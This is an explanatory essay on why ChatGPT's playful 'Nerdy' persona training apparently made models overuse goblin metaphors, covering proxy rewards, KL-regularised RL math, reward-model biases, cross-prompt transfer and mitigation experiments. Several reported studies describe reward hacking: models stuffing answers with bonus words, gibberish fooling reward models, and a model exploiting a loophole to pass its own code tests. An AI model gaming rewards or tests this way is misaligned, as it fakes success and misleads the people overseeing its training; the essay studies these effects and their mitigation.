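The Nerdy reward had to turn playfulness into a number, but playfulness can't be measured directly. A judge, whether a person or a model, can only look for signs of it in the text, such as jokes, odd comparisons and a mock-serious tone. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the trainers want.

A creature metaphor is an easy way for a model to sound playful. "There's a little goblin in your cache" takes only one playful noun, and the same noun works for almost any subject in which something goes wrong. The playfulness is also easy to recognise, because few textbooks would put it that way. A good joke about caches would be wittier, but the model would have to understand caches to write it, and the judge would have to understand them to appreciate it. If the joke and the metaphor earn about the same score, training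 will favour whichever the model produces more reliably.

The word "goblin" may also have been reinforced because it appeared in answers that scored well for other reasons. Oks (2026) makes this argument in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, using maize preparation as an analogy. Farmers in ancient Mesoamerica learned to soak maize in water and ash, which protected them from pellagra, a deficiency disease. They also blew on the maize before cooking it, which did nothing. They could see that the whole routine worked but not which part mattered, so they copied all of it. RL gives one score to a whole answer, and Oks argues that a model likewise reproduces everything in a high-scoring answer, including the incidental features.

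The comparison is imperfect. RL compares many answers, so an irrelevant word would appear in bad answers about as often as in good ones, and its gains and losses would roughly cancel. For goblins to become steadily more common, either the word itself had to raise the score or it had to keep appearing in answers that scored well for other reasons. OpenAI's audit fits both possibilities.

### How training magnifies a small preference

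Many developers train language models with a form of RL called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). OpenAI has not said which form it used, but GRPO shows how a slight preference can matter. The model writes a group of answers to one task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

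Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven answers score 0.70 and an eighth, which mentions a goblin, scores 0.72. The eighth is about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The same would be true if it had scored 0.90, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Real scores vary for many other reasons, and in any one group that variation would usually outweigh a bonus of 0.02. Over thousands of tasks, however, the other variation averages out, leaving the effect of the bonus.

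Left alone, this process could continue until every answer contained a goblin. Developers often restrain it with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises:

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drift. When β is small, the reward dominates and the model can move further from where it began.

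This problem has an exact solution:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", since the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. When the total is as high as possible, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve it. So the reward minus β times the logarithm of (trained probability ÷ starting probability) must be the same for every answer, and rearranging this gives the formula. Physicists call this exponential form the Boltzmann distribution. It also appeared in control theory long before chatbots, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

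Now suppose that the judge adds a constant bonus, D, to every answer with a creature in it. The formula multiplies the probability of each of those answers by an extra exp(D/β) and leaves the others alone, apart from the rescaling. Therefore:

trained odds of a creature = starting odds × exp(D/β)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that D is 0.2 and β is 0.1. Then exp(2) is about 7.4. A model that mentions a creature in 1 answer in 1,000 has starting odds of 1 to 999. Training raises them to 7.4 to 999, or about 7.3 answers in 1,000. If β is 0.05 instead, the multiplier is exp(4), about 55, and the rate reaches 52 in 1,000. Doubling the bonus also squares the multiplier, because the bonus is in the exponent.

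The formula also shows roughly how large the preference would have to be. Under the Nerdy setting, goblin mentions were about 40 times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. If answers with goblins remained fairly rare, a fortyfold rise needs a D/β of about 3.7. That could mean a bonus of 0.37 with a β of 0.1, or a bonus of 0.037 with a β of 0.01. OpenAI has not published the bonus or β.

These calculations assume that creature answers do as well as others on every other part of the reward. If the metaphors make answers less clear, and a different reward signal penalises that, only the net bonus counts. The calculations also assume that training continues until it reaches the best solution, but real training usually stops earlier and has a smaller effect. Finally, they assume that OpenAI used this kind of penalty, which some developers leave out.

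Finally, the formula assumes that the model can adjust the probability of each answer freely, but a real model can't because all its answers depend on the same weights. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the effect of this limitation in the simple case where an answer is either valid or invalid. When β is small and the model cannot reach the ideal solution, training tends to concentrate on fewer and fewer valid answers. A model that keeps using one metaphor is reminiscent of this, though the analysis concerns whole answers and not single words.

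A word's starting probability matters as much as the bonus. If that probability is zero, it stays zero after training, so the Nerdy reward could not have taught the model a word it never used. In practice, the same is true of very rare words. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 tasks with eight rollouts each. A word that appears in 1 answer in 1,000 will turn up about 800 times, giving the reward many chances to reinforce it. A word that appears in 1 answer in 10 million will probably not turn up at all, and then no score can make it more likely.

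### An experiment with a planted word

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created word habits in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO on two sets of tasks, instruction-following and health. A larger model judged the quality of each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to the score if the answer had one chosen feature. The researchers recorded the quality score separately, so they could see when the model began optimising for the bonus.

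In two of the runs, answers earned the bonus for using particular words. The habit took off at training step 116 on the instruction tasks, where the model began to stuff its answers with "empower", and at step 91 on the health tasks. The researchers dated the take-off to the point where the bonus was visibly inflating the scores and the favoured words had become common among the top-scoring answers.

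Training with the word bonus also made the model worse at following instructions. It scored 27.3 on a separate test, compared with 31.7 for the original model and 33.3 for a model that had the same training without the bonus. OpenAI reports no such decline with the goblins. Its reward probably favoured them much less strongly than a flat bonus of 0.5 would have, and it was one of many training signals.

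Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses for self-praise, for kindly phrases such as blessings, and for a rigid three-part format. Self-praise took off far later than the favoured words, at step 478 on the instruction tasks. Early in that run, answers that praised themselves had about half the odds of succeeding at their task that other answers had. Answers with the favoured words did about as well as others, slightly better on the instruction tasks and slightly worse on the health tasks. Ordinary training for quality therefore worked against self-praise but did little to hold back the words. This pattern rests on six runs, but it suggests why a goblin might catch on quickly. A vivid metaphor often comes with a lively explanation, which a judge of style would reward anyway.

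In the two remaining runs, the model did not start using kindly phrases more often in the instruction tasks or the three-part format more often in the health tasks. The researchers suspect that it produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, as expected from the argument about rare words.

### Judges with tastes that nobody planted

OpenAI did not add its bonus for creature words deliberately, so the experiment does not explain how a judge could come to favour them by accident. Research shows that reward models trained on people's preferences often develop such biases.

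*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models on pairs of answers in which one version had more of a feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models favoured that version over 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority about 40% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. In 2,500 examples from the models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have been enough to teach the models to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

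A score can rise even as the quality it should track gets worse. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) describes a model trained on checklists of criteria, whose total score kept rising while its score for conciseness fell. The model had learned to meet more criteria by adding irrelevant or redundant material. In a more extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search deliberately for failures. The search found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers at least 97% of the time, although random gibberish scored badly.

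Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, all built from versions of Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained both a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data, yet the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before anyone had trained them to score answers.

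This matters for the goblins because a judge built from a GPT model could have inherited that model's preference for certain metaphors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a reward model favours the style of the model it was built from and gives inflated scores to a chatbot that writes the same way. But OpenAI has not said what its judge was, and a preference for "Love" over "Freedom" in one-word answers is quite different from a preference for goblins in explanations of software.

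### "Delve", "nuanced" and other overused words

Chatbots had overused other words before "goblin". By 2024, researchers had noticed a sudden rise in "delve", "intricate" and similar words in scientific papers, and traced it to ChatGPT. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers several possible causes, including the original training data, the choice of algorithm, the habits of scientific prose and the preferences of the people who rate answers. It warns that it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

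Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the role of the raters. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and asked for continuations. One version had only its basic training, while the other was also trained on people's preferences. The basic version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the other 51.4 times, about 84 times as often. The two versions differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't show that the preferences were responsible.

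Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters. They showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings left after careless responses were discarded, people chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. This preference was statistically significant, though individual readers would hardly notice it in themselves.

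The drift formula shows how training could turn such a weak preference into a strong habit. In reward models, a 52.4% chance of winning commonly corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096. That gap multiplies the odds by 2.6 when β is 0.1 and by about 120 when β is 0.02. This is only an illustration, because the gap applies to whole abstracts with several such words, not to "nuanced" alone.

People seemed to dislike "nuanced". They chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, though they would need more data to be sure. They also suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Similarly, a goblin might charm a judge who sees it once but irritate a user who sees it every day.

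### Why goblins in particular?

OpenAI has not explained why its models settled on goblins instead of dragons or gnomes. The word's first appearance and its later frequency may have different causes, so each needs explaining.

The best-documented starting point is the models' own earlier usage. Ace Linguist's early chats and the Reddit thread of April 2025 both predate GPT-5, so the models were already mentioning goblins, and the Nerdy reward could reinforce this. But this doesn't explain where GPT-4o picked up the usage.

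The habit of mentioning goblins may have come from programmers. One commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" gathers the characters that a user types. Such creatures may be more common in writing about computers than in office conversation. In the Hacker News thread that pants2 started, an engineer with 20 years' experience could not remember hearing the phrase at work. A language model learns from writing, so it could still have picked up the habit there.

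Internet slang is another possible source of the goblins. "Goblin mode", which Oxford University Press named its word of the year for 2022, describes unapologetically lazy or greedy behaviour. The phrase is old enough to have been in the training data of every model involved. However, its meaning is a poor match, because it describes how people behave, whereas ChatGPT's goblins were mostly bugs, legal catches and other small troubles. The slang may have made the word more familiar, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT used it as a metaphor for such troubles.

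Some readers suspected the programmer Simon Willison of starting the habit. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, Willison (2025) nicknamed the model his "Research Goblin" because it was "very industrious, not quite human and not entirely trustworthy". The post appeared on 6 September 2025, at least five months after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, so it cannot be the sole origin. It could have encouraged the habit later if OpenAI trained on the post or on people's responses to it, but there is no evidence of that. Willison also used the word for the assistant itself, not for the problems it was explaining.

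Others suspected human raters. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their influence. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, half hoped that the raters "just love goblins". *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which collected these guesses, later said Alexander was right. That credit is partly fair, since OpenAI did blame a reward that favoured such metaphors, but its post doesn't mention raters. The published facts would fit equally well with a scoring model that favoured the same metaphors as the chatbot.

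A judge of nerdiness probably did not introduce the goblin mentions that predate the Nerd option, although earlier preference training might have. The judge is a much better explanation for the later growth than the slang or the programmers' folklore, which had been around for years and did not suddenly change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Giving every creature the same bonus would not quite explain the pattern either, because the formula would then multiply the frequency of all the rare creature words by about the same factor. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 2.75 times as common and "gremlin" only 1.52 times, which would require a bonus for "goblin" about 2.4 times the bonus for "gremlin". These figures are weak evidence about the Nerdy reward, because they cover all of ChatGPT and OpenAI has not said whether that reward had any part in training GPT-5.1. A larger bonus for "goblin"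 would still make sense, because "gremlin" is an established word for a technical fault, so using "goblin" instead is more obviously a joke.

Luck may also have played a part. When a word is rare, a few high-scoring answers that use it early in training can make it more common in the next batch, which gives it more chances to be rewarded again. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training with different random starting points and checking whether every run favours goblins or some favour another creature, such as gnomes.

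## How the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to training responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from answers without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together, by "nearly the same relative proportion". OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers, an effect researchers call transfer.

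Equal relative growth can hide very different absolute rates. Here is an example with invented numbers, in goblin mentions per 1,000 answers:

| | Before training | After training | Growth | Extra mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 20 | 80 | 4 times | 60 |
| Without it | 0.25 | 1 | 4 times | 0.75 |

Training quadruples both rates, but goblins now appear in about one in 12 answers for Nerdy users and about one in 1,000 for everyone else. OpenAI gives no absolute rates for either condition, so readers can't tell how common the habit became without the prompt during training.

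The parallel rise is consistent with transfer, but another reward signal that favoured whimsical answers under every prompt could also have raised both rates, even without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's audit makes this less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out among the signals it compared.

The figures from ChatGPT's traffic are harder to reconcile with the training test. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality but only about 1.6 times as common under the default one, which is far from the same proportion. The test followed one model through part of its training, while the traffic figures compare two finished products, and later training may have reduced the goblins in default answers. The test's samples without the Nerdy prompt may also have included other playful prompts. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

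### Why training under one prompt changes the others

Whatever the exact proportions, some transfer is easy to explain, since all the personalities share one set of weights. A simple way to picture the result is to split the model's tendency to mention goblins into two parts:

log odds of a goblin = shared part + part specific to the prompt

Suppose training under the Nerdy prompt adds 1.39 to the shared part. The odds of a goblin quadruple under every prompt, because exp(1.39) is about 4. Prompts that rarely produced goblins still rarely produce them, but the relative growth is the same everywhere, as in OpenAI's test. If training instead adds 1.39 to the part specific to Nerdy, the odds quadruple only under that prompt. The Nerdy reward does not favour this second outcome, because it never scores answers written without the prompt.

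Most real cases probably fall between these two. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove a formula for the in-between cases in a simplified model of RL. For a single training prompt and a rare behaviour, it comes to roughly this:

growth under another prompt ≈ (growth under the training prompt)^c

The exponent c measures how much the model's internal description of a prompt overlaps with its description of the training prompt. If a behaviour becomes four times as common under the training prompt, it becomes four times as common under a prompt with c = 1, twice as common with c = 0.5, and no more common with c = 0.

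If Nerdy training had caused all the growth between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the traffic figures would imply a c of about 0.58 for Quirky, 0.35 for Friendly and 0.13 for the default. The order is plausible, since Quirky is the closest of the three to Nerdy in style. The values themselves aren't very reliable, because the theorem is about a model that chooses among a few reasoning strategies and whose descriptions of prompts never change, and because OpenAI surely changed more than the Nerdy training between the two releases. A positive c also can't explain why mentions of goblins became rarer under Efficient and Professional.

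Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason for those declines. They start from a known formula for how the probability of an answer y to a prompt x changes when a model trains on many prompts at once:

rate of change of log-probability of y under x = average over all prompts x′ of Cov[r(x′, y′), K]

Here y′ is an answer the model gives to x′, r is its reward, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. K measures how much a change in the weights that makes y′ more likely under x′ also makes y more likely under x. Answers with goblins tended to score above average under the Nerdy prompt. If the weights that produce "goblin" under that prompt also help to produce it under the default prompt, K is high for those answers and the covariance is positive. Goblins then become more likely under both prompts.

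If every prompt had its own weights, K would be zero between different prompts and nothing could transfer. Li and colleagues checked this on a model with about 100,000 weights, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model answered 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the automatic marker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one, and the researchers varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

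Before this training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers the marker would accept. When the marker accepted a different mistake for each question, that share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same mistake for all 64 questions, the share averaged 16.0% after training, though the ten repeats ranged from 2% to 56%. In a control version with separate weights for each question, the number of questions that shared a mistake made almost no difference.

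The fall to 2.5% shows that transfer can also reduce a behaviour. Each question where a mistake was accepted made the behaviour more common across the model, and each question where it was rejected made the behaviour less common. Something similar may have happened with the goblins. If the Efficient and Professional prompts had rewards for brevity or formality, whimsical answers would have scored lower under them, and that could have outweighed the effect of the Nerdy training. Under the default prompt, a stray goblin in a correct and friendly answer may have barely lowered the score, so little would have countered that effect. OpenAI hasn't said whether the other personalities had rewards of their own.

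### An experiment built on the goblins

Shared weights make transfer possible, but they don't determine how much occurs. *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, an October 2026 paper partly inspired by the goblins, tests one idea about what determines the amount.

A chatbot's default persona is the helpful assistant it plays when it isn't told to play another character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of several language models as they played different characters. It found that the main dimension along which this activity varied lined up with the direction from the other characters to the default assistant. The newer paper proposes that the default persona also influences the model when it plays other characters. If so, training a model under a prompt close to the default should change this shared persona and affect its behavior under all prompts, while training under a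 prompt far from the default should change only the character that prompt describes.

A preliminary test showed the default's influence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%, whereas the untrained model with the same prompt accepted none. The untrained model accepted 76.1% of the requests when a prompt told it to accept everything.

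For the main experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and taught each of them four behaviours, one at a time:

- mentioning goblins
- reasoning briefly about maths problems
- agreeing with users about their arithmetic, even when they are wrong
- writing code that passes the tests it can see but fails hidden ones

The researchers repeated the training under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models (2 × 4 × 15). The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of an amnesiac, an angel and a secretary, a string of gibberish, and the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which the paper calls "playful mentor". They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

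All the goblin models learned from the same answers, which Qwen3-4B had been instructed to write under the playful-mentor prompt. Only the system prompt before the examples differed. The questions were ordinary user requests. For instance, when asked for the time in Perth, Qwen replied with ancient goblin wisdom about the sun and the stars.

After training, the researchers tested every model on new questions under its own training prompt and under the others. They left out any prompt that explicitly asked for the behaviour. Their measure of confinement is called narrowness:

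narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Narrowness is the percentage of answers that mention goblins under a model's training prompt minus the percentage elsewhere. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 5% elsewhere has a narrowness of 55 percentage points, and the figure falls to zero if the model mentions them in 60% of answers everywhere.

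The researchers also measured how far each prompt was from the default. Before any training, they gave the model 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt and recorded its internal activity at the last piece of the input. They averaged these recordings for each prompt to get a list of numbers called its persona vector. They then compared each persona vector with the default one using cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge, and averaged the distances over a band of the model's middle layers.

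Prompts farther from the default produced narrower habits. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. Correlations based only on rank order were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Distance therefore helps predict which of two training prompts will make a behaviour spread more, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The researchers warn against using it to estimate how far any particular behaviour will spread.

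They also tried to find where the habits were stored. While a trained model processed a question, they replaced part of its internal activity with that of the untrained model and checked whether the habit weakened. In models with a narrow goblin habit, replacing the activity at the system prompt weakened the habit substantially. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, whose habit was broad, the replacement worked at the short marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker is the same in every conversation, so a habit attached to it can appear with any system prompt.

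### The playful prompt kept most of the goblins in

The goblin results do not fit OpenAI's account well. When the researchers trained goblin mentions under the playful-mentor prompt, the habit mostly stayed there, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. It spread when they trained it under "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%. These results suggest that the habit is less likely to spread when it is trained under a prompt like Nerdy than under a generic one.

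The findings conflict partly because narrowness is a difference in absolute rates, while OpenAI reported relative growth. Across three training prompts that the researchers examined more closely, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others, a ratio of about 160 to 1. In ChatGPT, goblins were about 78 times as common with the Nerdy prompt as without it, so by the experiment's standard they were largely confined there too. But a rate of 0.4% can still be a large relative increase. If the untrained model mentioned goblins in one answer in 10,000, training would have made them 40 times as common under prompts it never used.

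A slight spread of the habit matters more to OpenAI than to a laboratory because 97.5% of responses come without the Nerdy prompt. Across that many responses, a rate that would count as near zero in the experiment can account for a third of all goblin mentions.

Something other than the difference between the prompts may also have kept the habit confined. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both traits. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, though often still in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training changed the model's general behaviour less.

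The playful-mentor prompt might have kept the goblin habit from spreading, because Qwen had written the goblin answers under the same prompt, and their playful tone would have matched what it already tended to produce there. But the prompt never mentions goblins, and in another test by Tan and colleagues, on insecure code, only prompts that described the unwanted trait kept it from spreading. The explanation therefore fits the playful tone better than the mentions of goblins. The Nerdy prompt also asked for playful language, so if this effect mattered much, it should have limited the spread in OpenAI's training too.

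*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post that reports its own experiments, argues that a model can tie what it learns to a phrase that appears in every training example, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment, irrelevant prompts partly or fully kept traits from appearing in answers without those prompts, but in the post's version of the Spanish experiment, they made the traits spread more.

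*The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes evidence that an unusual system prompt is not enough to confine a trained behaviour. In a separate test, its researchers trained Llama to give risky financial advice under an arbitrary system prompt, then asked it general questions. When the training prompt was "The session number is 849172", 57.1% of answers were harmful under that prompt and 48.8% under other prompts. When the training prompt cast the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The distinct character confined the behaviour better than the number did, as the persona idea would predict.

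A prompt's resemblance to the training prompt probably matters, as well as its distance from the default. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied which prompts brought back behaviours that inoculation had suppressed in Qwen2.5 models. The most effective prompts put the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the training prompt, and this similarity predicted the behaviours' return better than similar wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours, but it fits the ChatGPT figures, in which goblin mentions rose far more under Quirky and Friendly than under the default.

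### Earlier training can open the way

The experiments described so far started with models that had no goblin habit. GPT-5.4 was not in that position, because ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins since at least March 2025 and more often since GPT-5.1. To see what such a history might do, the researchers behind *The Persona Hierarchy Model* trained models in two stages. The first taught goblin mentions with no system prompt. The second taught them again under a particular prompt, and the results are averages over three such prompts:

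| Goblin training | Rate under the second-stage prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The contrast between 68.0% and 0.4% exaggerates what the second stage did, because the first stage alone had already brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%. It is fairer to compare the increases. After the first stage, training under a particular prompt added about 22 points under the other prompts. Without the first stage, the same training left the rate under those prompts at 0.4%, so the earlier training had made the habit spread much more from one prompt to others.

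The effect also appeared when the two stages taught different habits. When the first stage taught the model to mention goblins and the second taught it to agree with wrong arithmetic, the narrowness of the second habit fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Training on goblins had also moved the later prompts' persona vectors closer to the default, which the researchers take as support for their idea.

To test the role of distance more directly, they trained the model to answer under the playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. The training used 8,000 passages of web text and had nothing to do with goblins. It cut the distance between the two personas from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and the other habits then spread almost freely to answers without the prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 points to 5.6 for agreeing with wrong arithmetic and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on code tests, but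 for goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. An existing habit therefore seems to have mattered much more for goblins than closeness to the default did.

This suggests a revision to OpenAI's account that would keep its main point. Developers train a commercial chatbot in many stages, and much of that work concerns its default behaviour. If earlier stages had already made the GPT models slightly prone to mentioning goblins, the Nerdy reward could have strengthened a habit that all the personalities shared, instead of creating one in Nerdy that then spread. The spread would then depend on the order of training as well as on the reward. OpenAI has not published that order or reported how often GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt before the personality training began.

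The comparison with OpenAI's run has limits. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, are tiny compared with leading commercial models. Transfer can also differ between models of similar size. When Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same RL training in mathematics, the two changed in opposite directions on many other kinds of task. The goblin models also learned from examples that all contained a goblin and had the same system prompt, whereas OpenAI's run mixed the Nerdy prompt with others and its reward only tended to favour goblins.

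A more serious gap is the training method, because habits learned through fine-tuning may spread differently from habits learned through RL. The paper's one RL experiment rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems, with a loophole that let the model supply its own test and pass it automatically. After training under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade such tricks.

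Here RL under one prompt affected answers under all the others, much as OpenAI described. But cheating on tests also spread easily under fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that RL makes habits spread more than fine-tuning does. A direct test would be to train a small model with a bonus for mentioning goblins under the playful-mentor prompt, as Wang and colleagues did for words such as "empower", and then count mentions of goblins under other prompts. This would be cheap by the standards of this research and much closer to what happened at OpenAI.

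### A penalty for changing the default

If training leaks by altering the default persona, a developer can try to hold that persona still. The researchers call their method persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a second term to the quantity that fine-tuning tries to make small:

total loss = task loss under the training prompt + average of KL(original model ‖ trained model) under the default prompt

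The task loss is low when the model imitates the examples well. The KL divergence is low when the trained model, given no system prompt, assigns about the same probabilities to possible answers as the original did. The KL term therefore penalizes changes that appear without a system prompt, but not changes that appear only under the training prompt. An ordinary drift penalty applies under the training prompt, so it discourages the change the developer wants the model to learn.

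A variant called replay reaches much the same end without calculating the divergence. The developer collects the original model's answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training examples. The researchers tried both methods on the leakiest goblin case, training under "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model | Method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
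|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary training | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary training | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

Both methods removed about 90% of the leak without weakening the habit where the researchers wanted it. The researchers applied the penalty only under the default prompt, but goblins also became rare under prompts not used in training, including those for a noir detective and a journalist. This is some of the paper's best evidence that the different characters share something with the default. The penalty also worked for the risky financial advice, where harmful answers under other prompts fell from 48.8% to 3.3% with the session number as the trigger.

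More common training methods may do less to limit the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how unsafe advice spreads from one topic to another. For a given amount of learning, weight decay, which discourages large weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, barely changed how much the advice spread. The goblin experiments used LoRA, so this also removes the worry that LoRA itself strongly affected how far the habit spread.

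For RL, the researchers reversed the direction of the divergence, measured it on answers from the model being trained, and gave it a small weight of 0.05. In the programming experiment, this cut use of the loophole to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. An ordinary drift penalty of the same weight also stopped the model from using the loophole, but accuracy stayed within about three points of the untrained model's. Inoculation, which used a training prompt that openly invited the model to use the loophole, left loophole use between 23.3% and 45.1%.

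In that experiment, the cheating vanished even under the training prompt, where the penalty did not apply. The researchers suspect the penalty made cheating so rare that it seldom occurred during RL, leaving little to reinforce. A similar penalty in the Nerdy training might have removed the goblins from Nerdy too. It might also have made the playful style harder to learn, if that style was rare enough in the original model.

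Because the penalty keeps the default persona as it was in the original model, it could have stopped Nerdy training from adding to the habit. But the ChatGPT models already mentioned goblins in their default persona, and the penalty would have preserved that. To remove the existing habit, OpenAI would have needed to compare against a model that mentioned goblins less, or use replay examples with the goblins taken out.

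## How one model's answers passed the habit to the next

Transfer between prompts happens while a single model is training. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which the answers a model writes become training material and carry the habit into later training. It presents this as a loop of five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
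3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on those examples produces the tic more readily.

If that model then goes through RL with the same reward, the loop starts again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions goblins in 1 answer in 1,000 and each round of RL triples the rate. If the developer fine-tunes the next model on the answers given after RL, and it reproduces their goblin rate, it starts at 3 in 1,000 and RL raises that to 9. Two more rounds would raise the rate to 81 in 1,000, or about one answer in 12.

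In this example, RL multiplies the rate, and fine-tuning hands the higher rate to a model that would otherwise have started at 1 in 1,000. The table shows how various changes, made before the second model's training, would affect its rate:

| Change | Step it breaks | Mentions per 1,000 before RL | Mentions per 1,000 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | 9 |
| Remove the playfulness reward | 1 | 3 | 3 |
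| Correct the reward so that the tic earns nothing extra | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalise drift during RL | 3 | 3 | Between 3 and 9 |
| Keep answers with the tic out of the examples | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Put a prompt that asks for the tic before the examples | 5 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 3 and 9 |
| Remove the reward and keep the tic out of the examples | 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

The change at step 5 is inoculation, the method Tan and colleagues used to stop a model from picking up Spanish. Removing the reward stops the habit from growing, but the second model keeps the rate it inherited. Instructing the finished model not to mention goblins doesn't interrupt any of the steps, because it doesn't change the weights.

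The example assumes that the developer reuses rollouts at random. In practice, developers often keep only those with high scores, which can raise the rate further. Suppose 3 rollouts in 1,000 mention a goblin, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring quarter. If half of the goblin rollouts are in that quarter, 6 in every 1,000 kept rollouts will mention a goblin.

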